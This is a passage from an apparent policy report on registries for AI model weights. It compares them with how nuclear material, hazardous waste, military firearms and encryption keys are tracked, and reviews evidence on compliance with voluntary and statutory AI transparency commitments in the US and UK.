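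How weak this evidence is depends on how likely a quiet theft is to become public. Suppose each theft independently has a 5 per cent chance of becoming public. If ten had taken place, there would be a 60 per cent chance that the public had heard of none of them. If the chance were 50 per cent, at least one of the ten would almost certainly have become public. Nobody knows the true figure, and it probably differs a great deal between thefts by a careless employee and thefts by an intelligence service.

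The known leaks are also a skewed sample of the people who take weights. Both probably began with people who had permission to hold a copy, but such people may be more likely than spies to publish what they have, so the two cases don't establish that approved recipients are the main danger. A developer that planned its registry around these cases would mark each customer's copy and track deliveries carefully, which is worth doing. But it might neglect a forgotten backup on its own network, which a thief could copy and never publish.

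## Audits of cradle-to-grave tracking in other fields

No auditor appears to have published a test of a developer's weight registry. But governments have tracked other dangerous things from production to disposal for decades, and auditors and journalists have compared those records with what was in the storerooms. Nuclear material, hazardous waste and military firearms are physical objects, so a stolen item will be missing when the stock is counted. Encryption keys are more like weights, because a thief can copy a key and leave the original in place.

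### Nuclear material

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Department of Energy can lend or lease uranium and plutonium to universities, companies and other agencies. Nuclear material is often a powder or liquid, which can't carry a serial number, so the accounts record the mass held at each site. Holders report shipments and receipts to the government's central database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System. The Department runs the database and shares it with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian users.

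A plant that processes nuclear material also takes stock at intervals and works out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100.0 kg of plutonium, receives 20.0 kg and ships 15.0 kg. It should have 105.0 kg left, but staff measure only 104.6 kg:

100.0 + 20.0 − 15.0 − 104.6 = 0.4 kg

A thief may have taken the 0.4 kg, but it may also be stuck to the inside of a pipe, or the measurements may be slightly off. If the standard error is 0.2 kg for each of the two stocktakes and 0.05 kg each for the receipts and the shipments, and the errors are independent, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.29 kg. A plant with nothing missing would then show an apparent loss of 0.4 kg or more about one time in twelve, so an inspector would want an explanation but wouldn't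 assume a theft.

How much a discrepancy matters depends on what someone could do with the missing amount. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a threshold called a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed to make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The plant in the example would easily notice a sudden loss of 8 kg. But a plant that handled 4,000 kg a year and measured it to within 0.25% would have an error of about 10 kg, so it could lose enough for a bomb without the loss showing clearly in the balance.

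A thief could also take 0.2 kg between each stocktake and the next, which is less than one standard error, and have 8 kg after 40 stocktakes. Adding up the 40 balances would expose the theft. Each closing stock is the next period's opening stock, so the errors in the stocktakes between the first and the last cancel out, and the total has a standard error of only about 0.5 kg. But a constant fault doesn't cancel out. If the scale for deliveries read 0.5 per cent too high, the plant would appear to lose 4 kg over the same period even if nothing had been stolen.

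The central database depends on people reporting what they hold, and auditors found most of the problems in that reporting. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Management of Nuclear Materials Provided to Domestic Licensees* (2009) covers 40 facilities outside the Department. At 15 of them, the Department either lacked an accurate account of its material or had written off large quantities without knowing what had become of them. The auditors picked the 40 by judgement rather than at random, so the rate elsewhere may have differed.

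Waste processors could not show what had happened to 6,711 grams of "special nuclear material", a category that includes plutonium and enriched uranium, or to 35,269 kg of ordinary and depleted uranium. Depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, is toxic but can't be used as a bomb's explosive core. One processor was listed as holding 6,000 kg of depleted uranium received nearly ten years earlier. Its staff said the material couldn't still be there because they processed waste, but they had no proof of where it went. A manufacturer acknowledged having only 13 of the 533 kg in its account and said the rest of its depleted uranium was privately owned.

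Many of the write-offs dated from 2004, when the government asked holders what they had and changed the database to match. For the 40 facilities alone, the Department wrote off 20,580 grams of enriched uranium, 45 grams of plutonium and about 194,000 kg of ordinary and depleted uranium. The plutonium was well under 1 per cent of a significant quantity. The enriched uranium is harder to judge without knowing how enriched it was. Nobody had investigated whether the discrepancies came from waste, typing errors or theft.

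The auditors also found a 32-gram plutonium-beryllium source, a device that emits neutrons, in a college's storage area. Another college had sent it there in 1986 without reporting the transfer. The source stayed on the sending college's account until 2004, when the database's staff removed it, but nobody added it to the receiving college's account. It had been there for more than 20 years, unmonitored by its owner.

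The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General had found similar problems in 2001, when it audited the same loans, then spread over more than 300 facilities. Two licensed facilities that no longer existed still had material on their accounts. The Department promised periodic checks and made them a formal requirement in August 2006, but it had not carried out any by the 2009 audit. Officials said they had no authority to count the material at licensees' sites. The auditors replied that the Department was still responsible for its own property and that regulations required it to get written confirmation from every holder each year.

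New Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reporting rules took effect in January 2009, too late for the auditors to judge how well they worked. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Material Control and Accounting Security Measures*, from the same year, recommended training in material accounting for NRC managers who had no background in it.

### Hazardous waste

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act requires hazardous waste in the United States to be tracked by shipment, using a form called a manifest that travels with each one. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says the purpose is to ensure that waste sent to an outside facility arrives.

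The producer of hazardous waste starts the manifest by recording the waste's type and quantity, its destination and any handling instructions, then signs it. The driver signs at pickup. The receiving facility signs on arrival, and a signed copy goes back to the producer. If that copy doesn't come back in time, the producer has to file an Exception Report, according to EPA's *Integrating e-Manifest With Hazardous Waste Exports and Other Manifest-Related Reports*. A Discrepancy Report is due when the delivered load differs in type or quantity from what the manifest lists.

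The Exception Report is well designed because missing paperwork triggers it. A driver who dumps a load in a river won't report it, and the receiving facility may never have known the load was coming. But the producer expects a document and notices when it doesn't arrive.

In 2012 Congress told the EPA to build a national electronic system for hazardous waste manifests. The agency hoped that facilities would submit at least 75 per cent of manifests electronically by 2022. By September 2024 the figure was below 0.5 per cent, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Audit of the EPA's Fiscal Years 2024 and 2023 Hazardous Waste* (2026). Nearly everyone still fills in paper forms, and waste handlers then type the details into the system.

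Typing in manifest data produces many mistakes. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's e-Manifest System* (August 2026) examined manifests from 2022 to 2024. They contained about 356,000 different identification numbers for waste producers, of which about 142,000 (40 per cent) were invalid. About half of the 1,300 numbers for treatment, storage and disposal facilities were also invalid. Some 800 manifests listed volumes above 1,000 tons, which no shipping container can hold, and four listed close to a million tons.

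The invalid producer numbers are a smaller problem than these figures suggest. Waste Dive, a trade news site, reported that they accounted for only 1 per cent of the waste by tonnage, because most belonged to producers of very small quantities. Errors in quantity matter more. In one case someone entered tons instead of pounds, which inflated the recorded load by a factor of 2,000.

A weight registry could look good or bad depending on what its auditor counts. Suppose Larch's registry has wrong entries for 300 of its 806 copies, and all 300 of those copies are in the memory of serving machines that restart every week. Those errors affect 37 per cent of the entries but probably account for a small share of the risk. A single wrong entry for an archived copy of an unreleased successor would be much more worrying, even though it would be only about a tenth of one per cent of the entries. An auditor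 should therefore report errors by type of copy as well as the overall rate.

The EPA has started checking for impossible entries as users type them, and its system now warns users when a volume is too large for the container. A weight registry could easily do the same, rejecting a 35-gigabyte file on a 16-gigabyte drive or a new copy on a server the company scrapped last year. Such checks catch mistakes, but a dishonest person can still enter a plausible false number.

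Correcting the errors that get through has been slow. In July 2024 the EPA published a rule that gives handlers 30 days to fix a manifest after a state or federal regulator asks them to. As of May 2025 it hadn't authorised any state to apply the rule, so only the EPA could make such requests. Inspections have also fallen behind. Borst (2026) reported in *Watchdog* that a fifth of large producers went without oversight between 2020 and 2024.

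The EPA tried to increase the use of electronic manifests with a directive covering cleanups it ran itself. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal team, found that by April 2025 about 15 per cent of shipments from those sites used electronic manifests, while use elsewhere had changed little. Of the more than 1,100 waste-receiving facilities that had never used electronic manifests before that financial year, only 11 began to. The directive seems to have had some effect where the EPA was the customer, but hardly any elsewhere.

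The agency has proposed to end paper manifests. The Environmental Technology Council, an industry group, objects that the law doesn't require a fully paperless system. If that reading is right, Congress ordered the agency to build an electronic register without giving it the power to make anyone stop using paper. The council also estimates that software upgrades would cost each operator between $1 million and $3.85 million. Environmental groups support the change but want companies to keep paper backups. Waste Dive reported in August 2026 that a final rule could come the following January.

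### Military small arms

A rifle has a serial number stamped into the metal, which makes it much easier to track than powder or liquid. Each American military unit keeps a list of its weapons and checks it against the racks. The services also send information to the Small Arms and Light Weapons Registry, which the Army runs for the Department of Defense. If police find a military rifle at a crime scene, the registry should show its last known location or the unit responsible for it.

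Until the end of 2021, the duty to report a missing gun came mostly from the military's own regulations, though Congress had legislated on some related matters. A 1988 law required the Secretary of Defense to set up a central computer system for thefts and losses of military supplies, including munitions. Another provision from that year requires missing ammunition and explosives to be reported, within 72 hours of discovery if possible.

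In June 2021 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation of how well the US military tracked its firearms, which also ran in Florida Politics as *Associated Press investigation finds military weapons vanish, appear on streets*. The Army and Air Force couldn't readily tell reporters how many weapons they had lost in the previous decade, 33 years after Congress had asked for a central record of such losses. AP built its own database from criminal case files, property reports, internal analyses and registry data. It counted at least 1,900 firearms lost or stolen in the 2010s, some of which had turned up in violent crimes, and called that total an undercount.

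The Army's own numbers disagreed with one another even more than they disagreed with AP's.

| Basis of the count | Period | Army firearms lost or stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigation summaries | 2010–2019 | 230 |
| The same summaries, shorter period | 2013–2019 | 62 |
| Internal Army memos | 2013–2019 | 1,303 |
| Hand search after the AP report | 2010s | 469 |

Army officials said the memos included some combat losses and recovered weapons, and perhaps some duplicates. That could explain part of the gap. But one set of Army documents gave a total 21 times as large as another set's for the same seven years, and the Army didn't explain which weapons the hand search had left out.

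Part of the trouble was that the services defined a loss differently. AP's analysis of Marine Corps data found 204 lost or stolen firearms, 14 of which were later recovered. *Department of Defense reforms target U.S. military's missing weapons problem* (Hall and Pritchard, 2021) reported that the Marines' later official total was 31 because they had decided not to count any weapon that vanished in a combat zone, even one that fell off a vehicle. The Navy, relying on its official registry, reported no stolen shotguns, but AP found several listed in the files of the Navy's criminal investigators.

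A developer could shrink its count of lost weights in a similar way. It might leave out copies at a partner's site, or treat a missing drive as harmless because its data was encrypted. A rule that requires reporting lost weights would need to define what counts as a loss.

Pentagon officials defended the system by telling AP that they could account for more than 99.9 per cent of firearms, and a spokesman, John Kirby, once put the figure at 99.999 per cent, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military. The American forces have about 4.5 million firearms, so the first figure would leave up to 4,500 unaccounted for and the second only 45. AP's count of 1,900 is consistent with the first but not the second. Kirby may have meant a single year, but officials said elsewhere that about 100 firearms were unaccounted for in 2018 and again in 2019, which is also more than 45.

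The worst failures involved people who controlled the records. At one Navy unit in California, an inventory manager altered electronic records by moving items or claiming they had been transferred, and four trigger assemblies disappeared. Aboard the USS Comstock, sailors faked their checks and three pistols went missing. In Afghanistan, thieves took 65 pistols from a shipping container, and nobody noticed for at least two weeks, until someone found the empty boxes. An analysis of 45 Navy and Marine Corps investigations found that 55 per cent ended with no suspect and no weapon recovered, and that some records in those cases had been destroyed and others falsified.

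In 2012 the AP requested records from the registry where all four services were supposed to report weapons losses. According to WHYY's *For years U.S. Army hid, downplayed extent of firearms loss*, the official who oversaw the registry prepared an account of the Army's missing weapons, but his superiors blocked its release. Older losses were hard to reconstruct because the Pentagon kept the services' incident reports for only three years.

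Congress responded with a law in December 2021. The Secretary of Defense must now send the armed services committees a yearly report on thefts, losses and recoveries, covering 30 categories of weapons and explosives. The Secretary must also report each theft or loss to local police and the FBI's national crime database within 72 hours of confirming it. An amendment in December 2024 extended the yearly reports to 2029. Hall and Pritchard noted that the law moved responsibility from individual units to the top of the department.

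In 2024 a Senate committee spokesperson confirmed to The War Horse that the Pentagon had been filing the reports required by the law, but with a low-level classification that kept them from public view. The site contacted every member of the Senate committee and the leaders of the House one, and no lawmaker confirmed having read the reports. People outside the government therefore can't tell whether losses have fallen since 2021. In May 2024, 31 pistols went missing from Fort Moore in Georgia. The 72 hours also start only once someone has confirmed that a weapon is gone.

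### Encryption keys

An encryption key is a string of digits that locks and unlocks messages. A modern key is often 256 bits long, which a person can write down as 64 characters. Anyone with a copy of the right key can read the messages.

In the United States, the accounting rules for keys that protect national-security systems come mainly from the executive branch. They rest largely on a 1990 presidential directive, which gave the National Security Agency the leading role, and on instructions from a committee of agencies. Congress separately made it a crime to disclose government codes.

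Each organisation that holds such keys has a communications-security account, with a named custodian and at least one deputy. The account tracks each copy of each key by its title, edition and number. Electronic keys have similar labels, and the equipment that stores and transfers them keeps a log.

The record begins when an authorised office generates the key. The office sends it to an account, where the custodian checks the delivery and signs a receipt. A central office compares the receipt with the sender's report and follows up if either is missing. The custodian then issues the key to a user, who also signs for it and loads it into a radio or other device. When the key expires, one person destroys or erases it while another watches, and both sign the destruction report.

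Custodians also take inventories, usually twice a year and whenever a new custodian takes over. The central office compares each inventory with its own records, and auditors visit the accounts. A custodian who lost a key on paper tape would have trouble hiding the loss, because the central office would still expect either the tape or a destruction report with two signatures.

Governments rarely publish audits of their accounts of cryptographic keys, so there is no public error rate to compare with the figures for uranium or waste. But these accounts can miss copying. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling key lists to the Soviet Union in 1967. He photographed them with a miniature camera and put them back, so an inventory would have found every list in its place. For part of the time he was spying, he was also the custodian of such material on his ship.

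Walker retired from the Navy in 1976 but kept spying through people he had recruited until the FBI arrested him in 1985, after his former wife reported him. A destruction report with two signatures proves that someone destroyed the numbered copy, but it can't rule out that someone photographed it first.

The keys expire, which gives them a protection that weights lack. Military users change many keys daily or weekly, so a thief has to keep stealing new ones to read current messages. An old key still unlocks any messages from its period that an enemy recorded. A stolen copy of Larch would work as well in five years as on the day of the theft, although better models might have made it less valuable by then. A government that suspects a key has leaked can issue a new one, but a developer can't make a stolen copy of Larch stop working.

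In one way, weights are better protected than the keys Walker copied with a camera. A 35-gigabyte file is too large to photograph, so a thief needs time and either a drive or a network connection. A developer can monitor the use of drives and network connections.

### What carries over to weights

The table sets the four systems side by side.

| System | Unit tracked | Main legal basis in the US | Comparison that reveals a problem |
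|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Mass at each site | Atomic Energy Act and agency rules | Measured stock against the accounts |
| Hazardous waste | Shipment | Resource Conservation and Recovery Act | The producer's copy against the copy that the receiver signs |
| Military firearms | Weapon with a serial number | Military regulations, plus a statutory duty to report losses | Weapons on the racks against the list |
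| Encryption keys | Numbered copy of a key | Presidential directive and agency instructions | The custodian's inventory against the central office's records |

Naming a custodian helps only if the name is kept current. The Energy Department's programme offices were supposed to answer for the material they had lent, but after many reorganisations nobody could say which office was responsible for much of it. AI companies reorganise more often than government departments. For Larch, the registry should list a job title as well as a person for each copy, and a team should not be able to close until another team has signed for its copies.

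The plutonium source shows why both parties to a transfer should make an entry. If the database had matched each departure with an arrival, removing the source from one college's account would have left an unmatched entry, and someone could have telephoned the other college. Larch's developer and its cloud partner could each log transfers, and software could flag any that only one of them had logged. The signed receipt described earlier would provide part of this check, but only for transfers the developer knows about. Checking against the partner's full log would also reveal copies that an employee of the developer had sent without telling the registry.

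The waste system's Exception Report would work for weights with a shorter deadline. If the partner hasn't confirmed a transfer within a day, the registry could alert someone who had no part in sending it. The registry could also send an alert when a copy passes its expiry date and nobody has confirmed its deletion. Such an alert would have helped with the uranium at the waste processors, where staff recorded the material coming in but often not what happened to it next.

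Inventories work better when they are unannounced, because custodians who know that auditors are coming have time to tidy the records or borrow an item from another unit for the day. World Nuclear News' *NRC rapped over gun accounting* reports that an unannounced audit of the NRC's own property found widespread errors in its databases, including errors about the commission's firearms.

A surprise inventory can check a sample instead of everything. Suppose Larch's registry has 1,000 entries and 20 of them are false. An inspector who picks 50 entries at random and checks them on site has nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one false entry. Picking 150 raises the chance to 96 per cent. The inspector should also pick some disks at random and check everything on them against the registry, because checking only the listed copies can't reveal an unlisted one. The auditors found the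 plutonium source by looking in a storage area rather than by following the accounts.

The armoury cases show that the person who keeps the records shouldn't also run the inventory. A software company can easily forget this, because the engineer who maintains the registry is often the only one who understands it. That engineer could alter entries, as the Navy's inventory manager did, which is another reason to deposit the log's latest hash with someone outside the company.

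When a scan fails to find a copy that the registry lists, staff should have to give a reason before deleting the entry, and a manager outside the team should approve the deletion. Deleting the entry is the quickest way to tidy the record, as the Energy Department did with its uranium in 2004, but the missing copy may be on a drive that someone took home.

### Why the balance fails for copied files

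The nuclear balance can be rewritten for weights by counting copies instead of kilograms. Suppose Larch has 806 copies at the start of the month. Staff make 40 more, delete 46 and find 800 at the end:

806 + 40 − 46 − 800 = 0

Counting files is more exact than weighing plutonium, because copies come in whole numbers and weighing has measurement error. If the registry lists 800 copies and a thief takes a drive holding one of them from the archive, staff will find 799, one fewer than recorded. Developers should compare the two counts, because drives do go missing and the check costs almost nothing.

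If the thief copies the file onto their own drive, staff still find 800 copies and the balance is still 0. Counting every hour or scanning more accurately wouldn't help, because the theft changes the number of copies outside the company, which isn't in the equation. Walker's key lists passed their inventories for the same reason.

A positive balance in plutonium accounts means that some material may have left custody, and it tells investigators roughly how much to look for. A developer that finds one illicit copy of Larch learns nothing about how many others exist, because the thief could have made a thousand more in an afternoon. Seizing that copy may therefore change very little, whereas recovering a stolen rifle ends that rifle's case.

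Nuclear inspectors use container seals and storeroom cameras where the material balance is too imprecise to rely on. These let them tell whether anyone has opened a container since their last visit. This approach carries over to model weights better than the arithmetic does. The equivalent of a seal is a storage system that can't release a readable file without adding an entry to an append-only log, which an inspector could check for the whole period since the last visit. The log would need to cover every copy from the moment of its creation, because it can't show what was released before logging began.

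## Studies of compliance with mandates that had no statute behind them

Statutes require the tracking of uranium and hazardous waste, and the records still have large gaps. AI companies have mostly made promises instead. In July 2023 seven of them told the White House that they would, among other things, protect the weights of their unreleased models. Eight more companies signed up that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

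### Scoring the promises to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, not leaks or news reports. A company got a point for each question where its documents showed that the answer was yes.

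Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 per cent. The whole team then discussed the rest. The 76 per cent figure overstates how well the two researchers agreed, because about half of the final answers were "yes" and two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, which included phrases like "protect children" without defining what would count.

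The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Scores for securing model weights were much lower. The average is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 23 per cent in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which, as far as the researchers know, doesn't develop frontier models. The results table gives Palantir full marks by default, while the abstract counts it among the companies that scored zero. The other 15 companies together earned 8 of a possible 45 points, or 18 per cent.

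| What the company promised | Companies that published evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Store and work with weights in a secure environment | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Anthropic |
| Limit access to weights to staff who need it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

The scoring rules were strict. Anthropic had described tools for managing access but lost the third point because it hadn't said that the tools restricted access to weights in particular. Nvidia sells security services to its customers but earned no points because it hadn't clearly said that it used those services for its own models.

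A zero doesn't always mean neglect, either. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, which was Llama 3.3 for Meta and Stable Diffusion 3.5 for Stability AI. Anyone could download the weights of both models, whereas the promise covered proprietary, unreleased weights. The two companies still had weights to protect before each release, but an outsider would expect them to write less about doing so.

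The more important limitation for weight registries is that none of the three questions is about copies. A company could have scored 100 per cent without knowing how many copies of its models existed, because the White House had never asked it to count them.

### The objection that security is secret

A company might have kept its promise on weights and still scored zero. Companies have good reason to say little about how they guard their weights, since a thief could use the details. They had also promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on reporting their models' capabilities and limitations.

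This objection is largely right about what the score measures. If every published claim is true, the 15 companies had done at least 8 of the 45 things that the questions covered, and they may have done all 45 without disclosing the other 37. The real rate of compliance could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 100 per cent. It could also have been lower than 18 per cent if some claims were false, because the researchers scored what companies wrote and had no means of inspecting their systems.

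Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could weaken security, but note that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three questions. Anthropic could disclose that it had an insider-risk programme without explaining how to get past it, and the other companies could presumably do the same. This argument supports disclosing that a safeguard exists, but it is weaker support for disclosing the details an outsider would need to judge whether the safeguard was any good.

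Secrecy also can't explain all the low scores. Companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws in their AI systems, which only works if outsiders hear about the reward. The companies averaged 34 per cent on that commitment, and eight scored zero. Vague promises and a lack of interest seem to have played a part as well.

The study therefore shows only whether a member of the public could have confirmed that a company was keeping its promise, a narrower question than the one in its title. For weight security, this was usually impossible. That is a serious weakness in a pledge, because customers and journalists can't pressure a company over a broken promise they never learn about.

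The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before July 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for the eight that signed next. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the rest. But the early signatories included the largest developers, which probably had more security staff and published more documents to begin with. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

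They recommend that, about six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done to keep it and what they would have done anyway. Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its commitments to its actions, which makes its claims easier to check. A developer could do something similar for a weight registry by publishing the date and results of its last search for unlisted copies.

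### The British standard for recording algorithms

The UK government has tried to make its own departments publish what software they use. In November 2021 it issued the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe an algorithmic tool and explain why they use it. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* classes the requirement as government policy. The standard has two tiers, a plain summary for the public and a detailed one for specialists. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* notes that the records cover the data used to train a model, the technology behind it and the handling of risks.

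A public body fills in the template and emails it to a central team, which publishes it. The central team can therefore see who has submitted a template, but not which tools have gone unreported.

The standard was voluntary at first. The team behind it piloted it with police forces, regulators and central bodies in the first half of 2022. By early 2023 it had published six records, according to the team's account for the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. Two years later there were only 33. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised that figure and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk.

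By then the government had made the standard compulsory for central departments and for arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that ministers fund but don't run directly. Departments had until the end of 2025 to publish a record of every tool in scope that they had identified as of March that year. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that they met this target and that the total had reached 125 by April 2026.

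| Date | Published records | Average added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 6 | |
| January 2025 | 33 | About 1 |
| April 2026 | 125 | About 6 |

The pace rose about sixfold without a new statute. The policy probably caused some of the increase, but departments were also buying more AI in those years, so they had more to record. Parliament's criticism came in the same few months as the new target. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed, and the list may have grown without becoming more complete.

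Meeting the target was little evidence that a department's list was complete, because the target applied only to tools the department had identified. A department that used 20 tools meeting the definition and had found 15 of them by March would have met the target by publishing 15 records, but its list would have been 75 per cent complete. A department that searched less carefully would have had an easier target. The article cites no independent count of tools to check the records against.

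The target also left out arm's-length bodies, although the standard was compulsory for them. A separate policy sets out which tools are in scope and which are exempt. Digital Government Hub's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* (2025) dates that policy to December 2024. Some exemptions are reasonable, since a tool for catching fraud may become useless once fraudsters know how it works. But a reader who finds no record for a department can't tell whether it has no tools, has exempt ones or has forgotten to report.

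A developer that set its own target for a weight registry would face the same temptation to count only the copies it already knew about. It could keep a promise to "register every copy we have identified" without searching any disks. A better promise would name the storage systems that existed on a given date and commit the developer to searching all of them.

### The American inventories in 2022

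The United States tried something similar with its federal agencies, and researchers have examined the results more closely. In December 2020 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to list their uses of AI, share the lists with one another and publish them. The order exempted the military, the intelligence agencies and independent regulators. Other agencies could leave out sensitive uses and research and development. Each had to name an official responsible for carrying out the order, and later guidance set a March 2022 deadline for publication.

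Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, looked for inventories seven months after the deadline. They identified 220 agencies and smaller units that the order might cover. For each one, they tried the web address recommended in the guidance, searched the web and the agency's own site, and checked the government's central AI library. They found no inventory for 168 of the 220 (76 per cent).

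Some of those agencies may have had no AI to report, and the order didn't say whether such an agency had to publish anything. So the researchers looked at the 49 agencies where an earlier survey of AI in government had found machine learning. Of these, 23 (47 per cent) had published nothing.

Their comparison resembles the reconciliation described earlier, because the survey gave the researchers a list that didn't depend on what agencies chose to report. Wang and colleagues had no such list for weight security, and there seems to be none for British algorithms, so the evidence in those two cases doesn't give as useful an error rate.

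The inventories that agencies did publish were incomplete. Customs and Border Protection had built a public website about the facial recognition system it used at the border, but its parent department's inventory didn't include the system. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three of its offices, but none from its fossil energy office, which had boasted in 2020 of more than 60 projects using AI. The agencies had already publicised these systems, so they can't have been trying to hide them. More likely, nobody had asked the right office, or the office hadn't replied.

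Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of staff and expertise, made worse by unclear rules. The order used a broad definition of AI and didn't say which units had to report separately. A related order from 2019 told certain agencies to publish plans for regulating AI. By November 2022, only 5 of the 41 agencies that the researchers judged likely to be covered had done so. One of the five, the Department of Energy, had written "None" in every section. The researchers asked a member of the White House committee in charge which agencies the order covered, and got no answer.

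The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, learned that the White House science office had chosen 14 of the major civilian agencies for this task without telling them.

The researchers also considered whether agencies had ignored the 2020 order because they didn't expect it to last. President Trump signed it a month after losing an election, and agencies might have guessed that his successor would drop it. This would be a weakness of executive orders in particular, since a statute is harder to undo. The researchers couldn't rule this out, but their study gives reason to doubt that it was the main cause. Agencies also missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act, a statute Congress passed in December 2020.

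That is a small sample, and the four failures were connected. Agencies had to publish plans that followed a memorandum the president's budget office had not yet written. The government's personnel office had to send Congress a plan by May 2021, and GAO later established that it had done so in December 2021. Even so, putting a duty into a statute clearly didn't provide the staff to carry it out.

### What GAO found in the same inventories

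GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) at first appears to show better compliance. It covers 23 of the largest civilian agencies. Twenty had sent the budget office inventories listing a total of 1,241 uses of AI, and the other three reported no uses.

Comparing GAO's 20 out of 23 with the 52 out of 220 for which Lawrence and colleagues found an inventory doesn't show that reporting had improved. GAO looked only at large agencies, which have more staff, and it could see lists that the public couldn't. Agencies had marked only 888 of the 1,241 uses as fit for release, and for the rest they had answered no or left the question blank.

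GAO then checked the contents of the 20 inventories. Five gave complete information about every use they listed, and 15 had gaps or mistakes. In 346 cases the agency hadn't stated whether the system was planned or already running. Nine agencies had included research projects, which the rules excluded, and these made up 277 entries, or 22 per cent of the total. The State Department later withdrew 15 entries because they weren't AI. Four agencies had listed some uses twice.

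Agencies blamed staff errors and differing interpretations of the instructions. The Department of Veterans Affairs had entered "FDA approved" as a system's stage of development, and explained that none of the permitted answers fitted and there was no "other" option. A weight registry would have the same problem. If an engineer has to record a copy on a borrowed test machine and the form offers only "archive", "backup" and "serving", they will probably pick one at random.

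GAO compared the inventories with the official template, which was a good way to find faults in the entries that agencies had made, but it didn't search the agencies for systems that nobody had listed. The five agencies with complete information may still have left out half of their AI. Lawrence and colleagues could detect omissions, but they had only public documents and lacked GAO's access to internal ones.

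### Whether the statute improved completeness

In December 2022 Congress put the duty to keep AI inventories into the annual defence authorisation law. GAO's review came out a year later, but it covered inventories for fiscal year 2022, from before the statute took effect. It therefore cannot be used to compare inventories made under an executive order with inventories made under a statute.

There is less evidence from after the law passed. The Department of Homeland Security sent GAO its 2023 inventory, and GAO found that gaps remained. GAO had told 15 agencies to correct their inventories. By the middle of 2024, at least eight departments, including Agriculture, Commerce and Energy, still hadn't done so to GAO's satisfaction, although several had promised to finish by the end of that year.

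In a later report on generative AI, GAO counted 571 uses of AI in the 2023 inventories of 11 agencies and 1,110 in their 2024 inventories. Reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

A longer inventory can still be less complete than the one it replaces. If those 11 agencies had 800 uses in 2023 and 2,000 in 2024, to take invented totals, their inventories would have gone from 71 per cent complete to 56 per cent while nearly doubling in length. Nobody knows the real totals, and AI was spreading through offices quickly in those two years, so the growth in reported uses is almost no evidence of how complete the inventories were.

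Several other things changed at about the same time as the law. Lawrence and colleagues released their findings in December 2022, the month Congress acted, and soon afterwards at least eight agencies posted an inventory or explained why they had none. Nearly all the agencies that responded belonged to a group whose finances are under extra authority from the president's budget office, which suggests that the White House had contacted them. In October 2023 President Biden signed a further order on AI, and the budget office revised its instructions for the inventories.

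If reporting improved, the cause may have been the statute, the embarrassment, pressure from the White House or clearer instructions. The embarrassment is slightly more likely than the others to explain the first few additions, because the agencies responded so quickly. The evidence so far doesn't show whether the statute made the inventories more complete.

### What the three cases have in common

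The table compares the arrangements as they stood without a statute.

| | Company promises of 2023 | British standard | American inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | None required | A senior official for each record | An official in each agency |
| Deadline | None | End of 2025, for departments | March 2022 |
| Publication | Required for one commitment of the eight | Required, with exemptions | Required, except for sensitive uses |
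| Who checked | Academics, using public documents | A central team and a parliamentary committee | Academics, then GAO |

The companies' promises had the fewest of these features, and the promise about weights produced very little public evidence. The British standard eventually had all four, and its departments reportedly met their target. The American inventories also had an owner, a deadline and a duty to publish, yet nearly half of the agencies known to use AI published nothing on time. The British target applied to a definite set of tools on a definite date, so a department could tell when it had finished. American agencies had to work out for themselves what counted as AI and whether the order applied to them.

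Outside checking seems to have helped in both countries. The British total rose fastest after a parliamentary committee complained about it, and several American agencies acted within weeks of an unflattering study. Neither the committee nor the researchers could punish anyone. Because the lists were supposed to be public, they could only point out publicly when one was short or missing.

A weight registry can't be public, so its keeper would not face this sort of pressure. Researchers at Stanford could not learn from public sources that Larch's developer had stopped updating its entries. Enforcing a registry requirement would therefore depend much more on an inspector with permission to see the registry. The 2023 promises did not provide for an inspector. The White House accord of September 2026 mentions outside auditors, but a promise to have an auditor is also voluntary.

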